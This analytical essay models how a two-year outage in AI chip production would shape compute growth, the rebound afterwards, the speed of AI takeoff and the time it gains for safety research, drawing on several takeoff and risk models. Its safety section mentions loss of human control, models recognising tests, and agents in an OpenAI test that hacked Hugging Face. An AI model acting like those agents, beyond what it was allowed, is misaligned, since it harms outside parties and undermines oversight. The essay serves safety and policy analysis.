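Most of the algorithmic improvements made over two years of an outage would take effect as labs found them, rather than all at once when new chips arrived. If a new training method halves the compute needed at any scale, a lab can use it immediately on the chips it already has.

If algorithms become nine times as efficient during a two-year outage, effective compute rises ninefold without any new chips. When the factories reopen, each chip, old or new, does the work that nine of its kind would have done before the outage, so doubling the stock of chips still only doubles effective compute.

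The outage delays only gains in hardware and gains that depend on it. Finished chip designs are useless until a factory can make the chips. The chips that went unmade during the outage can be made up later, but only if production restarts well above its old level. Part of the benefit from scale-dependent improvements is also delayed until training runs grow.

During an outage, labs would also shift some chips to training, which would make the later jump in training compute smaller. An essay by Epoch AI estimates that even if investment in compute slowed, leading labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Suppose a lab raised its training compute fourfold this way during an outage and returned the chips to their other uses afterwards. If the world's stock then grew 10.4-fold and the lab kept its usual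 share, its training compute would rise only 2.6-fold from that higher level.

### Four versions of the first year

This example assumes that the compute stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year, that training compute changes in proportion to the stock, and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Effective compute therefore normally grows 7.5-fold a year. If an outage stops all new chips for two years while algorithms keep improving at their usual rate, effective compute at the restart is nine times its level at the start of the outage. On the old trend, it would have been 56 times that level.

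| Version | Growth of the stock in the first year | Growth of effective compute | Years of normal progress | Still behind the old trend by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity on trend | 10.4× | 31× | 1.7 | 2 months |
| Old capacity, newer designs | 3.5× | 10.6× | 1.2 | 9 months |
| Capacity where it stopped | 2.5× | 7.5× | 1.0 | 11 months |
| Capacity on trend, extreme scale-dependence | 10.4× | 108× | 2.6 | 5 months |

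The fourth column shows how long the same growth would normally take. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, for example, it takes 1.7 years to grow 31-fold.

If production capacity restarts where it stopped, effective compute does not jump. It grows at the same rate as before the outage, even though labs have two more years of algorithmic progress. The growth lost during the outage was all in hardware, and restarting at the old capacity does not recover it.

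With the old number of wafers and newer designs, the growth rate is about 40% above normal. This assumes that designs improve 1.3-fold a year, a deliberately low rate because the first chips after a restart would probably be old models. If the new designs were ready at once and had improved 1.5-fold a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the growth in compute per dollar, effective compute would grow 13-fold.

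The 31-fold jump depends on factories being able to make 6.25 times as much computing power when they reopen as when they closed. Most of the surge would come early, with the stock of computing power growing 2.6-fold in the first three months, slightly more than it normally grows in a year. Even so, effective compute would never rise above its old trend. The rebound would make up lost ground very quickly but leave AI about two months behind where it would have been without the outage.

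### Why scale-dependence works both ways

The last row of the table uses the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. If algorithms are always ahead of compute, the formula reduces to T². Capabilities then normally grow 6.25-fold (2.5²) a year, stay flat during the outage, and grow about 108-fold (10.4²) in the first year of a full recovery.

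Evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale therefore weakens one premise of the overhang argument, that progress would continue during an outage, and strengthens another, that a large jump would follow. Anyone who expects algorithms to advance at full speed without new chips, and also expects the same advances to produce a jump when the chips arrive, is counting those advances twice.

A middle case is more realistic than either extreme. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work of Gundlach and colleagues as showing that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Suppose labs could still get the 1.5-fold on a fixed stock of chips, and that the rest came from training runs that were growing 4.1-fold a year. Effective compute is then roughly

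E = a × C^1.36

where a grows 1.5-fold a year and C is training compute. The exponent is 1 plus ln(2.5/1.5)/ln(4.1).

In this version, effective compute grows 5.2-fold in a normal year. It rises 2.25-fold over the two-year outage, then 36-fold in the first year afterward if capacity is on trend. That 36-fold jump equals 2.2 years of normal progress, compared with 1.7 years in the standard version and 2.6 in the extreme one. The calculation is rough because the study's "small scale" models are far smaller than those a lab could still train during an outage.

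Scale-dependence can only enlarge an existing jump in hardware. If capacity restarts at the level where it stopped, even the extreme formula gives 6.25-fold growth in the first year, the same rate as before the outage.

### Longer outages and slower recoveries

Chip production would be unlikely to return to its trend on the first day, so the following table assumes that it restarts at its pre-outage level and then grows at a steady percentage rate until it reaches the trend. The table also assumes that better algorithms help at any scale and that algorithms improve threefold a year throughout.

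| Length of the outage | Production on trend at once | Back on trend after 1 year | Back on trend after 2 years | Never back on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10× | 8.9× | 8.1× | 7.5× |
| 1 year | 14× | 11× | 8.9× | 7.5× |
| 2 years | 31× | 18× | 11× | 7.5× |
| 4 years | 179× | 61× | 18× | 7.5× |

*Growth of effective compute in the first year after the restart*

The length of the outage matters much less if recovery is slow. When production takes as long to return to its trend as the outage lasted, effective compute grows about 11-fold in the first year, whether the outage lasted one year or two.

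Even that would be hard to achieve. Production would have to grow 6.25-fold a year until it was back on trend, about as fast as it grew in 2023. Epoch AI links that surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. After a two-year outage, returning to trend within one year would take almost 16-fold growth. The 179-fold jump in the bottom row mainly shows how quickly estimates become unrealistic when a model assumes instant recovery. It would require factories to become 39 times as productive while they were shut.

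The result also depends on how fast compute would have grown without the outage. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, with capacity on trend after two years, the first-year jump would be 78-fold, or 1.9 years of normal progress, instead of 31-fold. If the AI boom had cooled before the outage and growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year, there would be much less to catch up on, and effective compute would rise only 6.4-fold, or 1.2 years of normal progress.

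The faster algorithms improve, the less difference a burst of hardware makes. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, effective compute would grow 104-fold in the first year of a full recovery. But it would already have been growing 25-fold a year, so the jump would equal only 1.4 years of normal progress.

All these versions assume that algorithmic progress does not depend on new chips. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows with the running total of experimental compute, as in the simple research model, effective compute normally grows 6.25-fold a year. In the first year after a two-year outage, it would grow 27-fold with capacity on trend, a little less than in the standard version. It would grow 5.9-fold with the old capacity and newer designs, and only 3.8-fold with capacity where it stopped. If chip production recovered weakly,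 effective compute could therefore grow more slowly in that first year than it did before the outage, because researchers would still lack compute for experiments. AI systems that could do research with few experiments would reduce this effect.

After a blockade, effective compute seems more likely to rebound in two stages than in one large jump. Suppose TSMC and its suppliers doubled their output of AI chips immediately but made only old designs in the first year. Effective compute would grow 12-fold that year. If designs 2.2 times as powerful replaced the old ones at the start of the second year, effective compute would grow about 15-fold in that year. Together, the two years would bring about as much progress as 2.6 normal ones. Doubling output immediately is optimistic, though, given the shortages of packaging and memory.

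### Power and buildings

Data centres might not have enough electricity to run so many chips. In the version with capacity on trend, the world adds 9.4 times as much computing power in one year as it had at the restart. If the new chips needed half as much electricity per operation as the old ones, they would still draw almost five times as much in total as the old ones did. AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies would have to find several times that amount within a year.

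Without any additional electricity, data center operators could still replace old chips with new ones. If the new chips did twice as much computation per watt, replacing every old chip would double physical compute. Effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, would then grow sixfold, less than in a normal year, so a lack of electricity could by itself prevent the jump.

Fortune (2025) reported that a three-year wait for an electricity connection is typical in most of the United States. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that it expected connection times to increase by one to three years, with some projects taking as long as seven years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

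A two-year outage would give companies time to get through these queues. A project that had applied for power a year before the factories stopped might be connected just as they reopened, but somebody would have to keep paying for it until then. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), how quickly a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. But without chips, a data centre would earn nothing by opening early, so companies would lose their usual reason to hurry until a restart was in sight.

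If companies did wait for the restart before building, the delays would be long. Epoch AI's essay on lead times gives typical figures for each stage of expansion:

| What a lab needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
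| A new leading-edge factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though it considers a smaller effect plausible. Investors also prefer to expand in steps and see the returns on each step before paying for the next, so longer lead times delay each decision. They might be even more cautious after losing two years of growth.

The rule may be too pessimistic for a rebound. A tenfold increase after the outage would only bring the stock to a size the industry had already been planning for. Some projects also move much faster than average. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. According to later figures from Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute has also grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year the essay started from.

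### From delivered chips to trained models

New chips take months to become useful even when a building and power are ready. When tracking large American sites, Epoch AI assumes a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. An empty data centre finished during the outage could skip some of this work.

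Software takes time too. In Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a survey of 824 buyers of data-centre chips, only 6% could get a new AI cluster into productive use within two months of buying it. Another 38.5% needed four to six months, and 23% needed longer. Most of these buyers are probably less experienced than the leading AI labs, which work closely with chipmakers. But a lab that skipped a generation of chips would face more unfamiliar hardware than usual.

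A final training run would take perhaps another two to four months, followed by further training and testing. Chips delivered on the first day might therefore produce their first large model eight months to a year later. Customers and AI research agents would benefit sooner, because a lab can run existing models on new chips as soon as the chips work.

These delays would mostly postpone the jump without making it smaller. If every chip took six months to install, the same surge would arrive six months later. Limits on how many chips the industry can package, power or install each month would instead spread the surge over a longer period. Differences between companies would also spread it out, since a lab that installs its chips in two months will be training new models while another is still fixing its software.

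Much larger training runs might also waste some of the new compute. Genewein and colleagues warn that chips in very large clusters can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or one another. A lab that multiplied its training compute by ten might get considerably less than ten times as much useful work until its engineers adapted their software.

AI Impacts describes two extreme views of how well a lab could use a sudden increase in compute. In the first, capabilities depend only on the amount of training compute, so a lab can turn money into progress as fast as it can buy chips. In the second, a training run much larger than any before it brings almost no extra benefit. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie in between. A lab could get closer to the optimistic view by increasing the size of its runs in several steps, but each step would take months, so the gain would come gradually.

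### How much more capable AI would become

A 31-fold increase in effective compute does not make AI 31 times as capable in any ordinary sense. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal gain requires multiplying effective compute again.

Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per doubling of effective compute. At that rate, a normal year's 7.5-fold growth would add about 13 points, and the 31-fold growth of a full recovery would add about 22. Cunningham and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A full recovery would therefore add more in one year than the difference between those two models, but only 1.7 times the normal gain.

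The same jump looks larger on other scales. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models time horizon as a power of effective compute. At OpenAI, research compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, which in that model implies that time horizon rises roughly with the square root of effective compute. Time horizon would then grow five- or sixfold in the first year of a full recovery, compared with almost threefold in a normal year.

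If capabilities depend only on effective compute, AI would make 1.7 years of normal progress in the year after a full recovery, regardless of the scale used to measure it. If capabilities also depend on something that grows at its own pace, such as data from users or experience with earlier models, a full recovery in chips would bring less than 1.7 years of progress.

The relationship could also weaken in the largest models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports tests on Llama and Qwen models in which the gain in time horizon levelled off slightly among the largest. This may be largely because Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on the same body of text regardless of size, and correcting for such imbalances improved the fit. But a rebound would quickly push labs into a range of training compute where nobody had yet checked the relationship.

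## Would the rebound make AI takeoff faster?

A rebound could make takeoff faster, but probably by months rather than years, and only if takeoff happened within the first year or two after the factories reopened. In a simple calculation with a two-year outage and a full recovery, a takeoff that would normally last 27 months lasts 18. If the outage also slowed research, takeoff might last as long as it would have without the outage, and after a weak recovery it could last longer.

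### Distance and speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. He estimates its length by dividing a distance by an average speed.

The distance is how much more effective compute the later AI takes to train than the earlier one. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is limited. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a distance of about five orders of magnitude, while the relation between brain size and intelligence suggests about two.

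The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its parts add up:

g(effective compute) = g(algorithms) + g(compute per dollar) + g(spending)

In Davidson's simplest version, human effort alone covers half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. AI that takes over part of the research raises the average speed about 2.5-fold. Across many simulations with different inputs, the median takeoff lasts about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. Some of the inputs now look dated, such as Davidson's assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles only every two and a half years.

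His takeoff ends at roughly human-level AI. He expects getting from there to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AI that can do all research would multiply the effort going into algorithms more than tenfold.

AI that can do all research is equally hard to build whether the chips arrive steadily or in a burst, so a rebound changes only how quickly developers build it.

### A distance of two orders of magnitude

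Suppose AI that can do all research tasks needs 100 times as much effective compute as AI that can do only some of them. At the normal growth rate of 7.5-fold a year, getting from one to the other takes 27 months. The table below shows how long it would take if the less capable AI arrived on the day a two-year outage ended. The calculation, which is not Davidson's, assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year throughout and leaves out any extra speed from AI doing research.

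| Recovery | Time to cross the distance |
|---|---|
| Capacity where it stopped | 27 months |
| Old capacity, newer designs | 25 months |
| Production back on trend after two years | 22 months |
| Production on trend at once | 18 months |

The crossing takes 18 months because growth falls back to about tenfold in the second year. It would take 16 months if the 31-fold growth in the last row continued.

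Even then, takeoff would not end any earlier than it would have without an outage. It would start 11 months late and end about one month late, so it would be shorter only because the delay shrinks in between. Since effective compute never rises above its old trend, takeoff can't be shortened by more than the initial delay.

Growth of 31-fold a year is also within the range Davidson considered possible without any outage. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he writes that effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow 100-fold. In his fastest scenarios, much of the growth comes from labs putting a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. After a long shortage, labs would already have used up some of their room to increase that share.

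### If the outage also slows research

A different kind of model gives a less alarming answer. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), capability depends on how much research labs have done, and not directly on how much compute they have at the moment. The pace of progress is

pace = φ(F) × R^ε

Here R is the compute that labs use for capability research, and F measures how capable AI is. F is 0 for an AI that fully automates software engineering (an "Automated Coder") and 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε is 1/2, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If compute doubles every six months, takeoff lasts 18 months, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate as Gan reports it.

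The paper's equation can be applied to an outage, although the paper does not consider one. If compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and research keeps a constant share of it, takeoff without an outage lasts about 21 months. The outage cases assume that the factories close for two years and that the Automated Coder arrives on the day they reopen. If production immediately returns to the level it would have reached without the outage, takeoff again lasts about 21 months. Compute grows much faster than usual, but from little more than a quarter of what labs would have had at the same stage without the outage. If production restarts at its pre-outage level, takeoff lasts about 31 months.

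New chips would let labs train larger models almost immediately, as the first calculation assumes. They would also allow more experiments, but labs would still have lost two years of growth in research, as the second assumes. A saving of between zero and nine months therefore seems reasonable for a two-year outage followed by a full recovery.

### Before, during or after the rebound

The saving also depends on when AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research.

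If AI R&D were fully automated before the outage ended, AI would already be speeding up its own development when the new chips arrived. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that after full automation, software could double in quality nine times in about 17 months with no new chips. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of progress, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same nine doublings would take about 13 months with normal growth in compute and nine months in a full rebound.

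The 17-month figure may be too short for an outage. Chan and colleagues warn that it is based on data from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. In that case, the loop would run more slowly during the outage, and more of the acceleration would not happen until the rebound.

If AI crossed the threshold shortly after the restart, compute would be growing at its fastest. This surge would be temporary. Todd made a similar point about Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He wrote that an unusually large increase in training compute might have brought future capabilities forward, but that Anthropic could not keep increasing compute at that rate. After an outage, however, the capabilities that arrived during the surge might include the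 ability to do AI research. Progress could then keep accelerating after chip supply returned to normal growth.

Effective compute may not grow fastest right after chip production restarts. If production took two years to return to trend, effective compute would grow about 11-fold in the first year and 17-fold in the second.

If AI reached the threshold several years after chip production restarted, the rebound would hardly affect takeoff. If production returned to trend immediately, effective compute would grow 9.8-fold in the second year and 8.2-fold in the third, close to the normal 7.5-fold. Takeoff would start slightly late but proceed at about the same speed as it would have without the outage.

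### What the evidence from late 2026 suggests

AI already does a good deal of AI research. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

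Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

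People are still deeply involved, setting priorities and judging results. Researchers at OpenAI had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point of capability adds about 9% to research effort, less than the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold. They also cite a tentative extrapolation that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

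Suppose an outage lasted from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, labs would end the outage about where they would otherwise have been in February 2028. If a freeze in experimental compute slowed algorithmic improvement to 3.2-fold over the two years, labs would end it about where they would otherwise have been in the summer of 2027. In either case, OpenAI's goal for March 2028 would slip to some point in the first eight months after the restart, during any rebound.

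If a two-year outage begins soon, the rebound therefore looks somewhat more likely to overlap with the automation of research than to follow either alternative. An outage that began in 2028 or later would more likely end after AI had taken over most research. These forecasts are weak. OpenAI might miss its goal, and even if it succeeds, its AI researcher would work under human supervision, which could leave some tasks to people for years. The current pace is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the multiplier were nearer 1.3 or 3.

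### What would slow takeoff after an outage

Lower investment would slow takeoff most directly by reducing chip purchases. A temporary cut in research spending would matter less, at least for hardware. In Davidson's model, chip quality depends on cumulative spending on hardware research, which responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If growth in annual spending jumped from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%. Two years of lower spending would likewise have little effect on the total.

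Factories might also expand much more slowly than the AI industry is used to. Davidson guessed that world spending on AI compute would double about every three years once companies and governments recognised what AI could do. He based this on past growth in chip revenue, the time it takes to build a fab and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Actual spending has grown far faster, but his figure might suit an industry rebuilding after a war. Combined with yearly gains of 1.5-fold in compute per dollar and threefold in algorithms, that spending growth would make effective compute grow 5.7-fold a year. Crossing two orders of magnitude would then take 32 months, five more than normal.

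An outage would also give companies and governments time to get used to existing models. That time would affect what Davidson calls impact takeoff, the growth in AI's effects on the world, more than capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI can do. If AI stays under human control, he expects roughly three years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, but about ten years before companies use AI for nearly all economic tasks.

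The extra time could make the eventual impact smoother, because institutions would have adapted. It could also speed up that impact, because companies that had already reorganised their work around AI could use better models at once. The extra time might make little difference inside the labs, which Davidson expects to adopt AI for their own research almost as soon as it is good enough.

### What would speed it up

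Within the same year, labs might get more chips, better chips, unspent money and finished data centres, along with algorithms that help only in large training runs. Davidson's equation adds the growth rates of these inputs, so if several rise at once, the total rises by more than any one of them. AI that does research would increase growth further. But a shortage of any one input, such as electricity, could limit the gains from the others.

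Rivalry after a crisis could also speed up takeoff. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion might let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. Governments that had just gone through a confrontation over Taiwan would probably take that danger more seriously. They might direct scarce chips to one or two favoured labs, whose compute could grow much faster than the world's total.

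Labs under that pressure would be less willing to accept delays for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release after agents in one of its tests hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI tightened its controls. A company that had just lost two years of growth, and whose competitors were receiving the same new chips, might find it much harder to pause.

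These pressures could outweigh the forces slowing takeoff if a blockade had left the factories intact, especially if AI was close to automating research. But if a war had destroyed the factories, chips would probably be too scarce for any burst, however hard the labs raced.

### Fast growth and discontinuous growth

The blog Astral Codex Ten compares the kind of takeoff Davidson describes to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson gives a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress has no sudden breaks.

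A discontinuity is a sudden leap far above the existing trend. Davidson uses AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity, which is more than ten years of progress at the previous rate on one occasion. A full recovery from a two-year outage would bring 1.7 years of normal progress, spread over a year. Even under extreme scale-dependence, it would bring only 2.6 years.

To people outside a lab, fast growth could still look like a series of leaps. If a lab released a model every six months, effective compute would normally grow 2.7-fold between releases, but it would grow eightfold in the first six months of a full recovery. A lab willing to spend the time could release models more often instead of skipping intermediate ones.

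More chips would not create the runaway growth of some intelligence-explosion models either. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common equation for AI that improves itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

If r is 1, capability A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, so in practice the model stops applying some time before then. In the version where AI does all the research, more chips raise k but don't change r. A rebound would therefore make A grow faster and bring any such date closer, but it could not make exponential growth reach infinity at a finite date.

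Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date. For it to approach infinity at a fixed date, the time needed to build each new generation of AI must shrink rapidly towards zero. Extra chips can shorten a training run of a given size, but labs would probably use many of them for larger runs and would still need time to test the results.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long expected a different source of discontinuity, a new kind of AI so much better than current methods that past trends in compute no longer matter. Researchers could discover one with or without an outage, though a chip shortage might make them search harder. If they found one shortly before the factories reopened, the rebound would give it far more hardware within a year.

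## Would the time gained be worth much for safety?

The time gained would probably be worth something for safety, but much less than the length of the outage suggests. A two-year outage might delay a dangerous capability by six weeks to eleven months, depending on how well chip production recovered. After a strong recovery, the extra time would all come early, while models were still fairly weak, and safety researchers would lose months near the end. A war or a recession could also keep them from using the time they gained.

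### A calendar for a two-year outage

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as the ability to do AI research without human help, takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as labs have now. At the normal growth rate of 7.5-fold a year, labs would reach that level in 41 months. Now suppose an outage begins today and lasts two years, while algorithms still become three times as efficient each year. When chip production restarted, labs would have nine times today's effective compute, which normally takes 13 months to reach. They would still need a 111-fold increase, which would take another 28 months at the normal rate.

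| Recovery | Months until the capability | Overall delay in months | Months for the final 111-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | 41 | – | 28 |
| Production on trend at once | 42.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Production back on trend after two years | 46 | 5 | 22 |
| Old capacity, newer designs | 49 | 8 | 25 |
| Capacity where it stopped | 52 | 11 | 28 |

In every scenario, the outage adds eleven months to the early stretch, before labs reach nine times today's effective compute. The recovery then removes between zero and nine and a half months from the late stretch. If the recovery is full and immediate, the outage does net harm when a late month is worth more than about 1.1 early months. That threshold rises to 1.8 if production takes two years to return to trend, and to about four with the old capacity and newer designs. If capacity restarts where it stopped, safety researchers lose no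 late months.

A shortage of chips for experiments would improve the trade of late months for early ones. If algorithms became only 3.2 times as efficient during the outage and their efficiency then went back to tripling every year, a full recovery would leave 17 extra early months and ten fewer late ones. The delay also depends on how much effective compute a capability needs. One that needed only nine times today's level would arrive at the end of the outage, eleven months late, before the rebound could shorten the delay. For one that needed much more than 1,000 times today's level, a full recovery would erase nearly all of the delay.

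### Early months and late months

Months gained late in AI development may be worth more because researchers would have better models to study. A model close to the dangerous level can show faults that weaker ones lack, and it can do some of the safety research itself. Gan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

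Early lessons may also go out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that the main current methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to recognise more often when they are being tested. If a late month were worth three early ones for reasons like these, a two-year outage would do net harm after the two fastest recoveries in the table and net good after the other two.

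Months gained early have their own advantages. A discovery about how to control AI can protect every later model, so an earlier discovery protects more of them. Some basic research also has to be done in sequence, and better models can't always speed it up.

Governments also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. He writes that in four years, AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the big AI companies' software. But for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law, only the overall delay matters, and if compute fully recovers, that delay is about six weeks.

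An outage would give governments a chance to inventory the existing stock of chips while no new ones were arriving. Barnett argues that finding chips that companies have already sold is considerably harder than tracking newly made ones. Governments would have to hurry, because better algorithms would steadily reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Barnett classes that kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse.

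### What an economic model implies

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models the value of extra time during takeoff, the period from the full automation of software engineering (the Automated Coder) to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. The risk comes from "state hazard", which builds up with every month that AI of a given capability is in use, and "step hazard", which comes with each advance to a stronger AI. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both.

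If H is all the hazard added up over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An extra month lowers H by about

v = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. In Gan's main scenario, an extra month at the start of takeoff lowers H by 0.117. Later months lower it by less, and from about month 16 an extra month raises H, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

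This favours early months, but it assumes that safety research stays equally productive and that its lessons stay valid. Gan also tries a version in which productivity triples over the period and half the knowledge fades. The best time for a year-long pause then moves from the start to just after month nine. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately, so the timing matters less than pausing at all.

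The percentages depend on judgements about the risk of catastrophe and the productivity of safety research. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, and mentions forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25% and surveys of researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. For the productivity of safety research, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's view that strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats those rules as a 12-month pause during which compute stands still. This is the paper's closest case to an outage, but Gan assumes the 40% rather than deriving it.

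The paper also considers a pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. Compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab then passes each later capability level faster than it would have without the pause. This lowers the risk in the model, because the lab spends less time with each dangerous model and the step hazard doesn't depend on speed. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H during the wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards, which cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. If the lab pauses near the start and moves the freed research compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 20%. Most of the value of a pause therefore comes from what researchers learn during it.

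The small benefit of catching up would disappear if faster steps were disproportionately more dangerous, for example because labs skipped tests. Gan equates this possibility with the overhang worry. After an outage, labs that felt they had lost two years might well skip tests.

The result also depends on growing compute, which an outage lacks. If capability and compute both stood still for a year and then resumed their old growth, a lab that had learned nothing would have no extra chips to help it catch up. On Gan's figures, the wait would then raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points.

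Labs would still make progress during an outage, however. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so a takeoff that lasted 18 months at full speed would take about 32 on a fixed stock of chips. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes a two-year outage begins on the day the Automated Coder arrives. When the outage ended, labs would be about halfway to the final level of capability, a point they would otherwise have reached in month 15. The second half, which contains three-quarters of the danger, would take about three months without an outage. After the outage, it would take three and a half to four months if production immediately returned to trend, and about six if capacity restarted where it stopped.

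Safety researchers would lose no late time in this version. Capability here depends on how much research labs have done, and new chips only help them do more, whereas in the calendar new chips raise capability as soon as labs train on them. The real loss probably lies somewhere between the two.

The value of the extra time would depend on what safety researchers managed to do with the remaining chips. Gan modeled a rule that slows capability research by limiting its share of compute. An outage slows research in much the same way. When safety research achieves nothing in the model, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. In ten versions where safety research does work, the same kind of rule lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points.

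### Safety research during an outage

A fixed stock of chips need not hold safety research back much, because safety research uses few of them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a lab spends 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable and 4% on other research, including safety. The lab could double its compute for other research by moving one-sixteenth of the compute it uses for capabilities research.

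Gan assumes that half of the growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns from watching its models in use, and that compute has diminishing returns for the other half. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% would then speed up learning by about a fifth, and devoting every chip to safety would make it only 2.7 times as fast as at 5%. Nobody has measured these returns, but if Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a chip shortage would slow safety research less than capability research.

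Safety researchers would also have longer to study each generation of models. Effective compute would grow threefold a year at most, instead of 7.5-fold, so researchers might finish examining one model before the next replaced it. They could look inside existing models, improve the systems that monitor AI agents and test those systems against deliberate attacks. They could not check whether their methods worked on much larger models. AI agents could help, but they would need chips too, and people would have to judge whether the agents' results were sound.

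Engineers with too few chips for their usual experiments might also move to safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety while it delays its next model. But Anthropic chose that delay for safety reasons. A lab that had not chosen to slow down might instead assign its spare engineers to recovering the lost progress.

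A war would make all of this harder. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts secret government projects, attacks on data centres and "little room for safety research", let alone cooperation, if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting. Governments might classify the results of any safety work that continued, which would stop other labs from using them. Sabotage on both sides could also delay advanced AI considerably, as the post points out, but few people would be free to work on safety during the delay.

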